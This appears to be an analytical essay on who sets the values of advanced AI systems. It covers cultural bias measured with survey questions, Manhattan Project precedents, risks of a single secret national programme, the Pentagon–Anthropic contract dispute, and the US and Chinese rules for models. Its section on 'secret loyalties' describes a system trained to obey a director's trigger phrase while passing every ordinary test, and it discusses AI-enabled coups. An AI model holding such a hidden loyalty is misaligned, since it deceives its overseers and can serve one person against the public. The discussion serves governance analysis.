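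Human judges have similar freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two collections of human judgements used for alignment and found that the people comparing answers had excessive freedom to decide which was better. Using broad moral words does not remove this freedom. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what it means to tell a model to be "just", and expects the answer to vary with culture, language and era.

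Zhang and colleagues treat these disagreements partly as drafting faults, and want developers to use them to find passages that need rewording. Clearer wording would probably make the models more consistent. OpenAI could add a sentence requiring every science course to include evolution, or one letting parents leave it out. Both would be equally clear and would give the judges less to argue about, but whoever chooses between them takes a side between the parent and the biologists.

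### Whose values fill the gaps

When the specification doesn't cover a question, a model still answers, and its answer depends on its training. Researchers have tried to find out whose values such answers reflect with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981.

The Economist put survey questions to 25 leading models in 2026, and Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) covers the results at length. Most of the models gave answers that were more secular and more supportive of personal freedom than those of people in Western democracies. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 of the questions. They correlated best with Germany's (0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand, and worst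 with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked 14th. On most of the questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. Pourdavood deliberately chose questions that divide countries, so the gap is probably smaller on less contentious subjects.

Models lean the same way when they give advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models about ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (most group-minded) to 5 (most individualist). On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country, and the gap for Nigeria was 1.85 points. The exception was Japan, whose users the models treated as more group-minded than the survey suggests, perhaps because of old stereotypes in the training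 text. Putting advice and survey answers on the same scale is questionable, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size.

Training a model in another country or questioning it in another language does not reliably remove its lean toward Western values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language but still matched those of rich Western democracies best. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that even the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the question, in no consistent direction.

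None of this work can place a model's values precisely. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models and confirmed the Western lean in all ten that answered enough questions. But in 42% of model-question pairs, answers varied more when the question was reworded or repeated than they did between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model as far on a cultural map as some countries are from each other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) had more success comparing models. Its scores shifted by over a fifth of the scale depending on the framing, but twenty models kept roughly the same order.

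An obvious remedy is to tell the model where its user lives. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested this with four models and 101 survey questions. Naming the user's country moved GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 17% of the greatest possible distance but brought them less than 1% closer to local opinion. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.4 to predict what people in that country would say, its answers came about 7% closer. The model evidently had some knowledge of local opinion that it did not use in its own answers.

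Whether a model should use that knowledge is also a question about values. A model that matched national opinion might give a gay teenager in Jordan the advice he was hoping to escape. A programme's staff can learn from the surveys that their model resembles a German more than a Libyan, but not whether they should change it.

### How far agreement on the essentials goes

Home-schooling and arranged marriage may seem minor next to the reasons people fear AGI. Hardly anybody wants human extinction or mass killing, and a programme could forbid both in its specification without consulting anyone. Gabriel calls this sort of aim minimalist, meaning that the developer aligns the system with some plausible set of human values and avoids disaster, without looking for the best set.

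People agree on more than those two prohibitions. Gabriel notes that human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, for different reasons in each, and that most people accept some protection from physical violence. AI judges also agree more about human rights. In *UDHRBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok assessed whether answers violated human rights, and each pair's agreement was between 0.66 and 0.70. That is well above the 0.42 for judges of OpenAI's specification, though the comparison is rough because the tests were different.

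Someone who thinks a careless programme would probably kill everyone can reasonably care most about preventing that. To her, a future run on German or Nigerian values would be enormously better than no future. She might spend most of the budget on the technical part, but she would still have to make choices about values.

People disagree even about killing. Pourdavood's questions included abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty, which he chose because countries disagree about them so much. A programme under the defence department would face a harder case in nuclear deterrence. The United States deters nuclear attack by threatening to kill enormous numbers of people in return. A system that refused any part in mass killing would refuse to help maintain that threat, and many people who dread nuclear war would want it to help.

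A ban on mass killing could also mean either that the system must not kill or that it must stop others from killing. Suppose it discovers that a friendly government is preparing a massacre, and the people it answers to order it to do nothing. People who feel equally strongly about massacres may disagree about whether they want a machine that would disobey.

People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Compton allowed only a tiny risk that the atomic test would destroy the world. An official who feared China might accept a far larger risk from AGI while also opposing extinction.

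Most of what an AGI did would fall outside both prohibitions. The minister can move her march without killing anyone. A careful government could use the system to read everybody's messages, rig every election and stay in power for a century without breaking either rule.

The programme could add more rights, but Gabriel describes a trade-off. Rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only certain acts. Rights to things such as health care would give the system more guidance but have less support. General principles have a similar problem. A review he cites found that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and whom they applied to.

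Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. A company that sells a model to accountants needs its customers to agree on little. A single programme would serve a whole country or alliance, for nearly every purpose, so it would have to settle many more questions with less agreement.

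## Who would decide by default in a single secret programme?

Someone inside a single programme would have to settle the questions on which the country had not agreed. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders had to decide whether to drop the bomb on a city without warning, which was clearly a question of values rather than a technical detail. Historians can trace in its declassified papers who made that choice, who objected, and how far the objections got.

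### The Interim Committee

As the war in Europe ended in May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed an Interim Committee to advise President Truman on using atomic weapons and on postwar atomic policy. It met eight times from 9 May, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as his alternate. The other members were Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Karl Compton, the president of MIT; Ralph Bard of the Navy Department; William Clayton of the State Department; and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and would soon be secretary of state. None of the eight held elected office. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) explains that the committee was "interim" because Stimson had formed it without Congress's knowledge.

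Four physicists served as the Interim Committee's scientific panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The group rejected this because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners to the site or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. It decided instead that the Army should bomb, without warning, a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. A separate group under Groves drew up a list of four cities. Stimson struck out Kyoto, the cultural capital, and Nagasaki took its place, so one official's view of what deserved protection changed which city the Army bombed.

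The committee may have been mostly confirming an earlier choice. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified papers, includes the report Groves prepared for Truman's briefing on 25 April. Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Byers quotes minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military overseers already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. Yet many of the scientists had worked on the bomb because they feared a German one. In March 1945 Groves and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but that they would still need to go ahead. Groves also worried that backing away from using the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

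Historians disagree about how much was left for Truman to decide. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and war. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls his decision one "not to override previous plans". If Bernstein and Norris are right, the people who planned the project set the default, and Truman let it stand. A president who took office halfway through an AGI programme could similarly inherit a specification. He could order a new one, but he would need to know what was wrong with the old one, and his main advisers would be the people who had written it.

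### What the scientists wanted, and where it stopped

Several scientists at the Chicago laboratory tried to change the plan. In June seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States support around the world, start an arms race and make international control of atomic weapons harder. The seven scientists wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

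Arthur Compton, who sat on the scientific panel that would judge the report, forwarded it to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memo. Byers thinks he meant to weaken its effect, since he assured Stimson that the panel would deal with it in a few days and wrongly told him that Franck's group had ignored two considerations. Burr is kinder, noting that Compton doubted the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them.

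Four days later the panel replied, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members also told the committee that their colleagues disagreed, and said they had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee confirmed its plan on 21 June. Harrison summarised the Franck group's arguments for Stimson five days later, on 26 June.

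Bard, a member of the committee, then dissented. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, so that the United States would keep its standing as a humanitarian nation. Some evidence suggests that he put this to Truman in person, but he later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the effort in 1939, tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers accepted that the United States might in some circumstances have to use the bomb. But they asked Truman not to do so unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then.

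Truman never saw Szilard's petition. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that Groves had insisted it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August, and when it reached Stimson's office, an assistant filed it as secret.

The same month, at Compton's suggestion, Farrington Daniels polled scientists in Chicago. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave them five options:

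| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
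| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Of the 150 voters, 124 wanted some kind of demonstration. Only 23 chose the option closest to the panel's advice, but few (19) wanted to rule out military use in that war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is hard to interpret because it could mean destroying a naval base or setting off a bomb over an empty bay. The sample was also limited, since section chiefs showed the questions to some of their staff, Daniels left out two parts of the laboratory, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. Nobody polled the project as a whole, and Chicago may have been unusual. Byers notes that its main technical work was finished, which left time to think about consequences, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs and few people there questioned the work.

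Secrecy made that almost impossible, because most of the workforce did not know the project was building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the military stopped the petition from circulating because its wording implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. He told Teller that scientists had no business meddling in politics, though he had himself signed the panel's advice on how to use the bomb a month earlier.

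Dissent was also risky. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces a letter that Groves sent to Winston Churchill's science adviser on 4 July, while Szilard was still collecting signatures. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found later lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is a reasonable inference but lacks direct proof.

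Some people in authority did hear the objections. Lawrence suggested a demonstration to the committee, the panel reported that scientists disagreed, and Stimson read a summary of the Franck group's case. Officials also took up an idea that many of the scientists shared, telling Stalin about the bomb before using it. But most of the dissent reached senior officials late, and through people who had already made up their minds. Those people may have been right about Japan, but the scientists had no way to make them answer the argument.

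### What Congress knew

Congress was in a worse position than the scientists. In 1944 it approved $800 million for the project under the heading "expediting production", but only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, as the journalist Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

Other members of Congress could see that the project was very large. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described growing impatience among members who "can find out nothing officially" about a project with 120,000 employees. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote mostly about how to handle Albert Engel, who sat on the House subcommittee for military spending. Engel said he had a duty to find out what the money was buying, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature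 of the project himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of its spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel for a while.

Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge, with the president's permission. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking all of Groves's stories at face value.

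The War Department also turned away a Senate committee that wanted to visit the plutonium works in Washington State. Harry Truman, who had chaired the committee, became vice president in January 1945 and president on 12 April, but he did not learn the full scope of the project until Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. Groves expected the first bomb to be ready in about three months.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) lists minimal notification to Congress among the practices that later secret programmes took from the Manhattan Project. The article is mainly about the more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures of the project's secrets. Groves seems to have been better at keeping information from Congress than at preventing leaks.

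### Adding one sentence to a specification

An AGI programme could leave the decision to an even smaller group. For example, its director might want to add one sentence to the specification telling the system to follow orders from the president's office in a declared emergency, even if a court has ordered otherwise.

If a company did this today, a judge or a newspaper that distrusted its model could use a competitor's model that lacked the sentence. Hadshar and Davidson, in their analysis for Forethought, point out that competition also encourages developers to guarantee that their systems serve society and are not biased towards the developer. A single programme would have no rival to lose customers to. It could also keep its best system to itself, because nobody would be forcing it to sell. The people trying to hold it to account would then have much weaker tools than the people they were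 investigating.

Somebody would also have to find out about the sentence in the specification. The director might classify the specification or publish it without that sentence. An outside researcher could look for signs of the sentence in how the system behaves, but only if she had access to the system and knew how such models work. With only one programme, most people with that knowledge would work for it. Hadshar and Davidson expect fewer outsiders to have both the skill to expose malpractice and a reason to do it.

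A president has limited attention and could not closely direct five companies, each with its own executives, lawyers and investors. He could direct one programme much more easily. If he pressed a company's chief executive to add the sentence, she might refuse, since it would hurt her business without benefiting her. A programme director whom he had appointed and could dismiss would have less reason to refuse.

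A busy president might instead leave the director alone. Harris and Harris (2025) worry about this in *America's Superintelligence Project*, their report on how a national project could work. They suggest that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody had made the appointment with that in mind. They add that the formal head of a chain of command does not always make the decision. Even with nuclear weapons, some base commanders have had delegated authority to launch so that they could respond quickly.

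In an ordinary agency the director would probably have to show the sentence to constitutional lawyers, other departments and a congressional committee. The Harrises describe two pressures against doing so in a superintelligence project. Consultation takes time, and people who think they are in a race will not want to delay. Each extra person is also another possible leak. So the director would consult people who already had clearance and were in the building. They might be very able, as the Interim Committee's members were, but none of that committee's members was there to speak for the workers living around the war plant or for the taxpayers.

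Finally, somebody has to train the system on the new sentence. In 2026 that takes many engineers, any of whom could object, resign or talk to a reporter. The Harrises expect automated research agents to reduce the number of people needed to run a laboratory's most advanced work to a handful, perhaps one. AI agents that simply followed instructions would make the change overnight without telling anyone.

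Human staff were a weak check on the wartime project. Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos, but Byers names only Joseph Rotblat as a notable exception to the general willingness to continue after the German threat faded. But the few who objected left a record that others could use later. The programme could train its AI agents to refuse unlawful work and report it, which would make them better witnesses than most employees. However, that training would restrain the director, who would have to approve it.

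A sentence about courts and emergencies might reach a committee, but most choices about an AGI's values would seem too small. For example, someone would write the instructions for the people who rate its answers, and decide whether a blunt reply to a question about immigration should score above a tactful one. Thousands of such choices would shape the system, too many for a committee of eight to review. By default, whoever was preparing the training data that week would make them, possibly without the director ever knowing.

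### Loyalties that nobody wrote down

The director might be able to control the system without changing its specification. He could have it trained to obey him secretly, for example by treating a certain phrase as proof that he was giving the orders. In every ordinary test, the system would behave as its specification required. It would be intent-aligned with the director instead of the principals named in the specification.

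Hadshar and Davidson call this a secret loyalty. They think a single project could probably install one undetected more easily than one of several companies could, again because fewer independent experts could expose it. This is one of their main reasons for thinking that centralisation raises the risk of a coup. Soldiers and officials might come to depend on a system for their communications, planning and intelligence, and discover only in a crisis whose orders it followed.

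Competition would help less against a secret loyalty than against an open change to the specification. Companies do not let rivals inspect their weights or training data, so a competitor would see only the model's behaviour, which would not reveal a well-hidden loyalty. Having several companies helps more indirectly. If one company's model has been corrupted, the government and the public can still use the others, and can ask experts who do not work for that company to investigate.

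A government programme might be better protected than a company against some insiders. Situational Awareness says AI companies have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. Background checks and constant monitoring would make it harder for a junior engineer to make the AI secretly loyal to himself, or for a foreign agent to tamper with it. They would do little to stop the director, who would receive the monitors' reports.

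### The case for elected government

Aschenbrenner's reply is that superintelligence will concentrate power whoever builds it, and that an elected government is the least bad holder of that power. In *The Project* he considers it quite plausible that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The company head would not need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The public would also have had no say in choosing this person and no way to vote them out.

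History also supports Aschenbrenner's argument. The American military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, and it has done neither. He credits the constitution, the courts, and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders, all long tested in America. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Nobody thinks the way to restrain a government with nuclear weapons is to give several companies their own. He considers a government project conservative compared with the radical proposal of handing military power to chief executives.

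A president who answers to courts and voters seems a more legitimate holder of such power than a company founder, but the institutions Aschenbrenner trusts depend on conditions that his project could remove. Generals can refuse an illegal order because it needs people to carry it out. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive would no longer need his staff. A president would likewise no longer need the programme's staff once it had automated their work, or, in time, soldiers once the armed forces relied on it. A court can strike down an unlawful rule only if somebody brings the rule before it, which secrecy could prevent. Voters can replace a president only every few years, which is too slow if the danger is concentrated in one year, as Aschenbrenner expects.

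The nuclear comparison also has limits. The Harrises say that people operating nuclear weapons choose roughly where to aim and whether to launch. Officials can control those two decisions with codes, keys and second signatures. But someone instructing an AGI could ask for almost anything, including help persuading their own supervisors. The Harrises also warn that the system might learn to persuade its operators to do things they normally wouldn't.

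Aschenbrenner says that a new project should not repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress and the vice president. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks would be. He also wants an alliance of democracies, partly because allies would act as a check. His model is the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But Burr records that the Interim Committee recommended revoking that clause on 21 June 1945, before the bomb had been used and at the same meeting that confirmed the plan to bomb Japan without warning.

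Hadshar and Davidson make this point more generally. A single project could have good checks on paper, but they would be a matter of policy, and its leaders could abandon them once they had enormous power. A company cannot abolish its competitors by changing a policy. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan for a single project that they consider anywhere near robust enough.

Aschenbrenner's argument supports giving elected government the final say over the most powerful AI systems, but it does not show that government should be the only developer. Congress decides what counts as a safe aircraft without designing one, and when a crash raises doubts about its rules, investigators can compare the products of several manufacturers. Aschenbrenner may be right that regulation would be too slow, but a programme that moved too fast for regulators would also move too fast for the courts and Congress.

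### A few executives instead

Control is already concentrated without a single programme. A few executives approve the AI specifications that affect hundreds of millions of people, and can change them without anyone's vote. The Harrises think concentrated power is as much a problem in private laboratories as in a national project. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

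The Harrises report that, much like Compton with his covering memo, some laboratories' policy teams filter what the government hears. They also report that many technical researchers want to share concerns with officials but are not allowed to. Their sources are anonymous and some clearly have grievances, so the pattern is more believable than any single story. It suggests that organisations that think they are building something decisive tend to be secretive, whoever owns them.

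Having several companies doesn't guarantee several sets of values. Models from different developers tend to reflect a similar secular and individualist outlook, so a devout user in Lagos who dislikes one company's model may dislike its competitors' models for much the same reasons. Competition protects people best against a developer that does something its rivals would not, and hardly at all against assumptions that the whole industry shares. Unlike a chief executive, an elected government could at least claim a mandate to change those assumptions.

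Outsiders have more ways to push back against a company than against a secret programme. Congress can summon its executives, a court can order it to hand over documents, customers can leave, and an engineer who resigns over the specification can take her knowledge to a competitor. These all depend on the company being separate from the government and from its rivals. In a single secret programme, an engineer who resigned would have no other frontier developer to join in her own country, and she could go to prison for explaining why she left.

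Much therefore depends on whether the companies stay close together. If four or five remain within a few months of the leader, competitors can offer something better when an executive abuses a specification, and the government can turn to them. If one company pulls far ahead, perhaps because its models have begun to improve themselves, its chief executive would be in the same position as the director of a single programme, but no president could dismiss him. In that case Aschenbrenner's preference for elected government looks much better. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the extra danger from centralising depends on how concentrated power would have become anyway, and nobody yet knows how far apart the leading companies will be.

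## What have governments done when they had a say over an AI system's values?

No government has publicly run a single national AGI programme, so nobody can check directly how an elected government would specify the system's values. But governments have tried to control the values of AI systems built by others. American officials have done this as customers of AI companies, and Chinese officials have done it as regulators. An American defence agency has also paid researchers to copy chosen people's judgement into software.

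### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American military and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

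In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

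Hegseth, like Aschenbrenner, based his argument on the authority of elected officials. On this view, the law already limits what the president may do with the armed forces, so a supplier that adds its own limits is claiming a veto it has no right to. Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces was not up to "unelected tech executives". Officials also worried that an officer trying to stop an incoming missile would not have time to call Anthropic for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said the company had told him that officials would have to call in real time to get one.

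Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But he said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also objected to existing surveillance law, which Anthropic argued "was not written to address" some kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an American agency can often buy people's location records from a data broker without a warrant. When analysts had to read the records by hand, most people were protected because there were too many records to read. A model could read all of them and write a page on every churchgoer or union organiser in a city, and each step might be legal.

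Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises a puzzle about this dispute. If mass surveillance is already illegal, and autonomous weapons would probably violate international law at present, then a clause allowing only lawful uses excludes both. Anthropic would not have needed to name them, and the department would have had no reason to object if it did.

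One answer is that the department's own lawyers would be the first to decide what is lawful, perhaps in a classified opinion that no outsider could challenge. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a department directive, which the department can rewrite. A prohibition that names the forbidden use depends much less on those lawyers, but it gives the company a say in what the words mean, which is what Hegseth objected to.

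### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

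Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government might also use the Defense Production Act to merge the AI companies. If Hegseth had used the Act, a court might have had to decide whether the state can compel a developer to drop limits on its own model. He took the other course, so that question is still open.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

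Hegseth had used two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might tamper with the system | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Lin found that the government had designated Anthropic to punish it for criticising the administration, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped most of that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only the reason that it could not trust the company. Lin did not rule that a supplier may set limits for the armed forces. In her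 view, the department could simply have bought its AI elsewhere.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view of the same dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract covered an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that this was not punishment for speech.

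Both incidents look less serious in Lin's order. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?*, which is more sympathetic to the government, cites reports that the operation was in Venezuela and that Anthropic thought it might have broken the terms of service. Without the classified details, it is hard to say how worried a reasonable official should have been.

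Katsas's opinion counts both the contract and the constitution on which Anthropic trains Claude as restrictions. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the government also feared hidden guardrails that enforced the company's "private view of morality". Deleting two sentences from the contract would not have removed that fear, because a model trained on somebody's principles may refuse a task that the contract allows. To be sure the model will obey, an official has to control the specification, or at least the training.

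Neither side had a good way to check on the other. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and Lin noted that nobody had explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. But those tests cannot show whether the model's users obey the law. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had to rely on the department's word that they did.

### Where the dispute stands

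Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude remains barred from the department's supply chain because only one of the two designations is no longer in effect.

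The military still had access to AI after the break. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency and NASA started using its new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

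Anthropic's refusal therefore protected its conscience, and perhaps its reputation, more than it protected anyone from surveillance. It also made the disagreement public, with the two sides arguing over the clause in front of journalists and judges who could read the emails.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has also tried to specify how a model should respond. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity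 and inclusion). Trump's main examples came from earlier products, including an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can therefore comply partly by disclosure, for example by publishing its specification or the standing instructions it gives the model. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the system.

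The White House budget office issued a memorandum on 11 December 2025 telling agencies how to apply the principles. At a minimum, an agency must get the seller's acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. But the budget office set no national test or pass mark, so each agency judges a model largely from documents the seller wrote.

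An early complaint concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The next month Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to bar it from government, partly on the grounds that it could not meet the order's principles. In September the government's purchasing agency signed an agreement offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. Officials may have thought xAI had fixed the problem, but the episode gives reason to doubt that a neutrality rule will bind the administration's friends as tightly as its critics.

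A government can reasonably require its software to be truthful, and an agency can test much of that, but neutrality is harder to test. If a civil servant asks a model whether a hiring programme for disabled veterans is fair, one answer could stress equal treatment and another could stress past disadvantage, and both could contain only true statements. Because the order uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma, a nervous company can probably guess which answer is safer.

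Another president could name different ideas. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order telling agencies to advance equity in their use of AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. So companies selling to the government faced nearly opposite instructions within two years.

### China's examination in core socialist values

China has gone much further in turning political values into a test. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued interim rules for generative AI. The rules require providers to "uphold core socialist values" and ban, among other things, generating content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or break up the country. The Communist Party's official list of these values includes democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and honesty. Most of the words would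 be unremarkable in an American company's specification, so the limits on what a model can say come mainly from the prohibitions and the testing.

A national standards committee turned the rules into numbers in February 2024, and its requirements became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. They list 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. The others include discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Before launching a service, a company has to pass several tests:

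- It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It draws from a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should decline. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It draws from another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

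Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all. It also has to inspect at least 4,000 random items from its training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

In China, companies assess themselves first, and then officials run their own tests. In *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of one AI company who said the company failed at first for reasons nobody made clear. It guessed at the problem, adjusted its model and passed months later on the second attempt. Companies evidently could not learn everything officials wanted from the published pass marks. The pass marks did not stop the industry, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

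The rules seem to have changed what Chinese models say about politics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones. The centre is part of a rival government, but the way DeepSeek's chatbot responds to questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre makes the direction of the result easy to believe.

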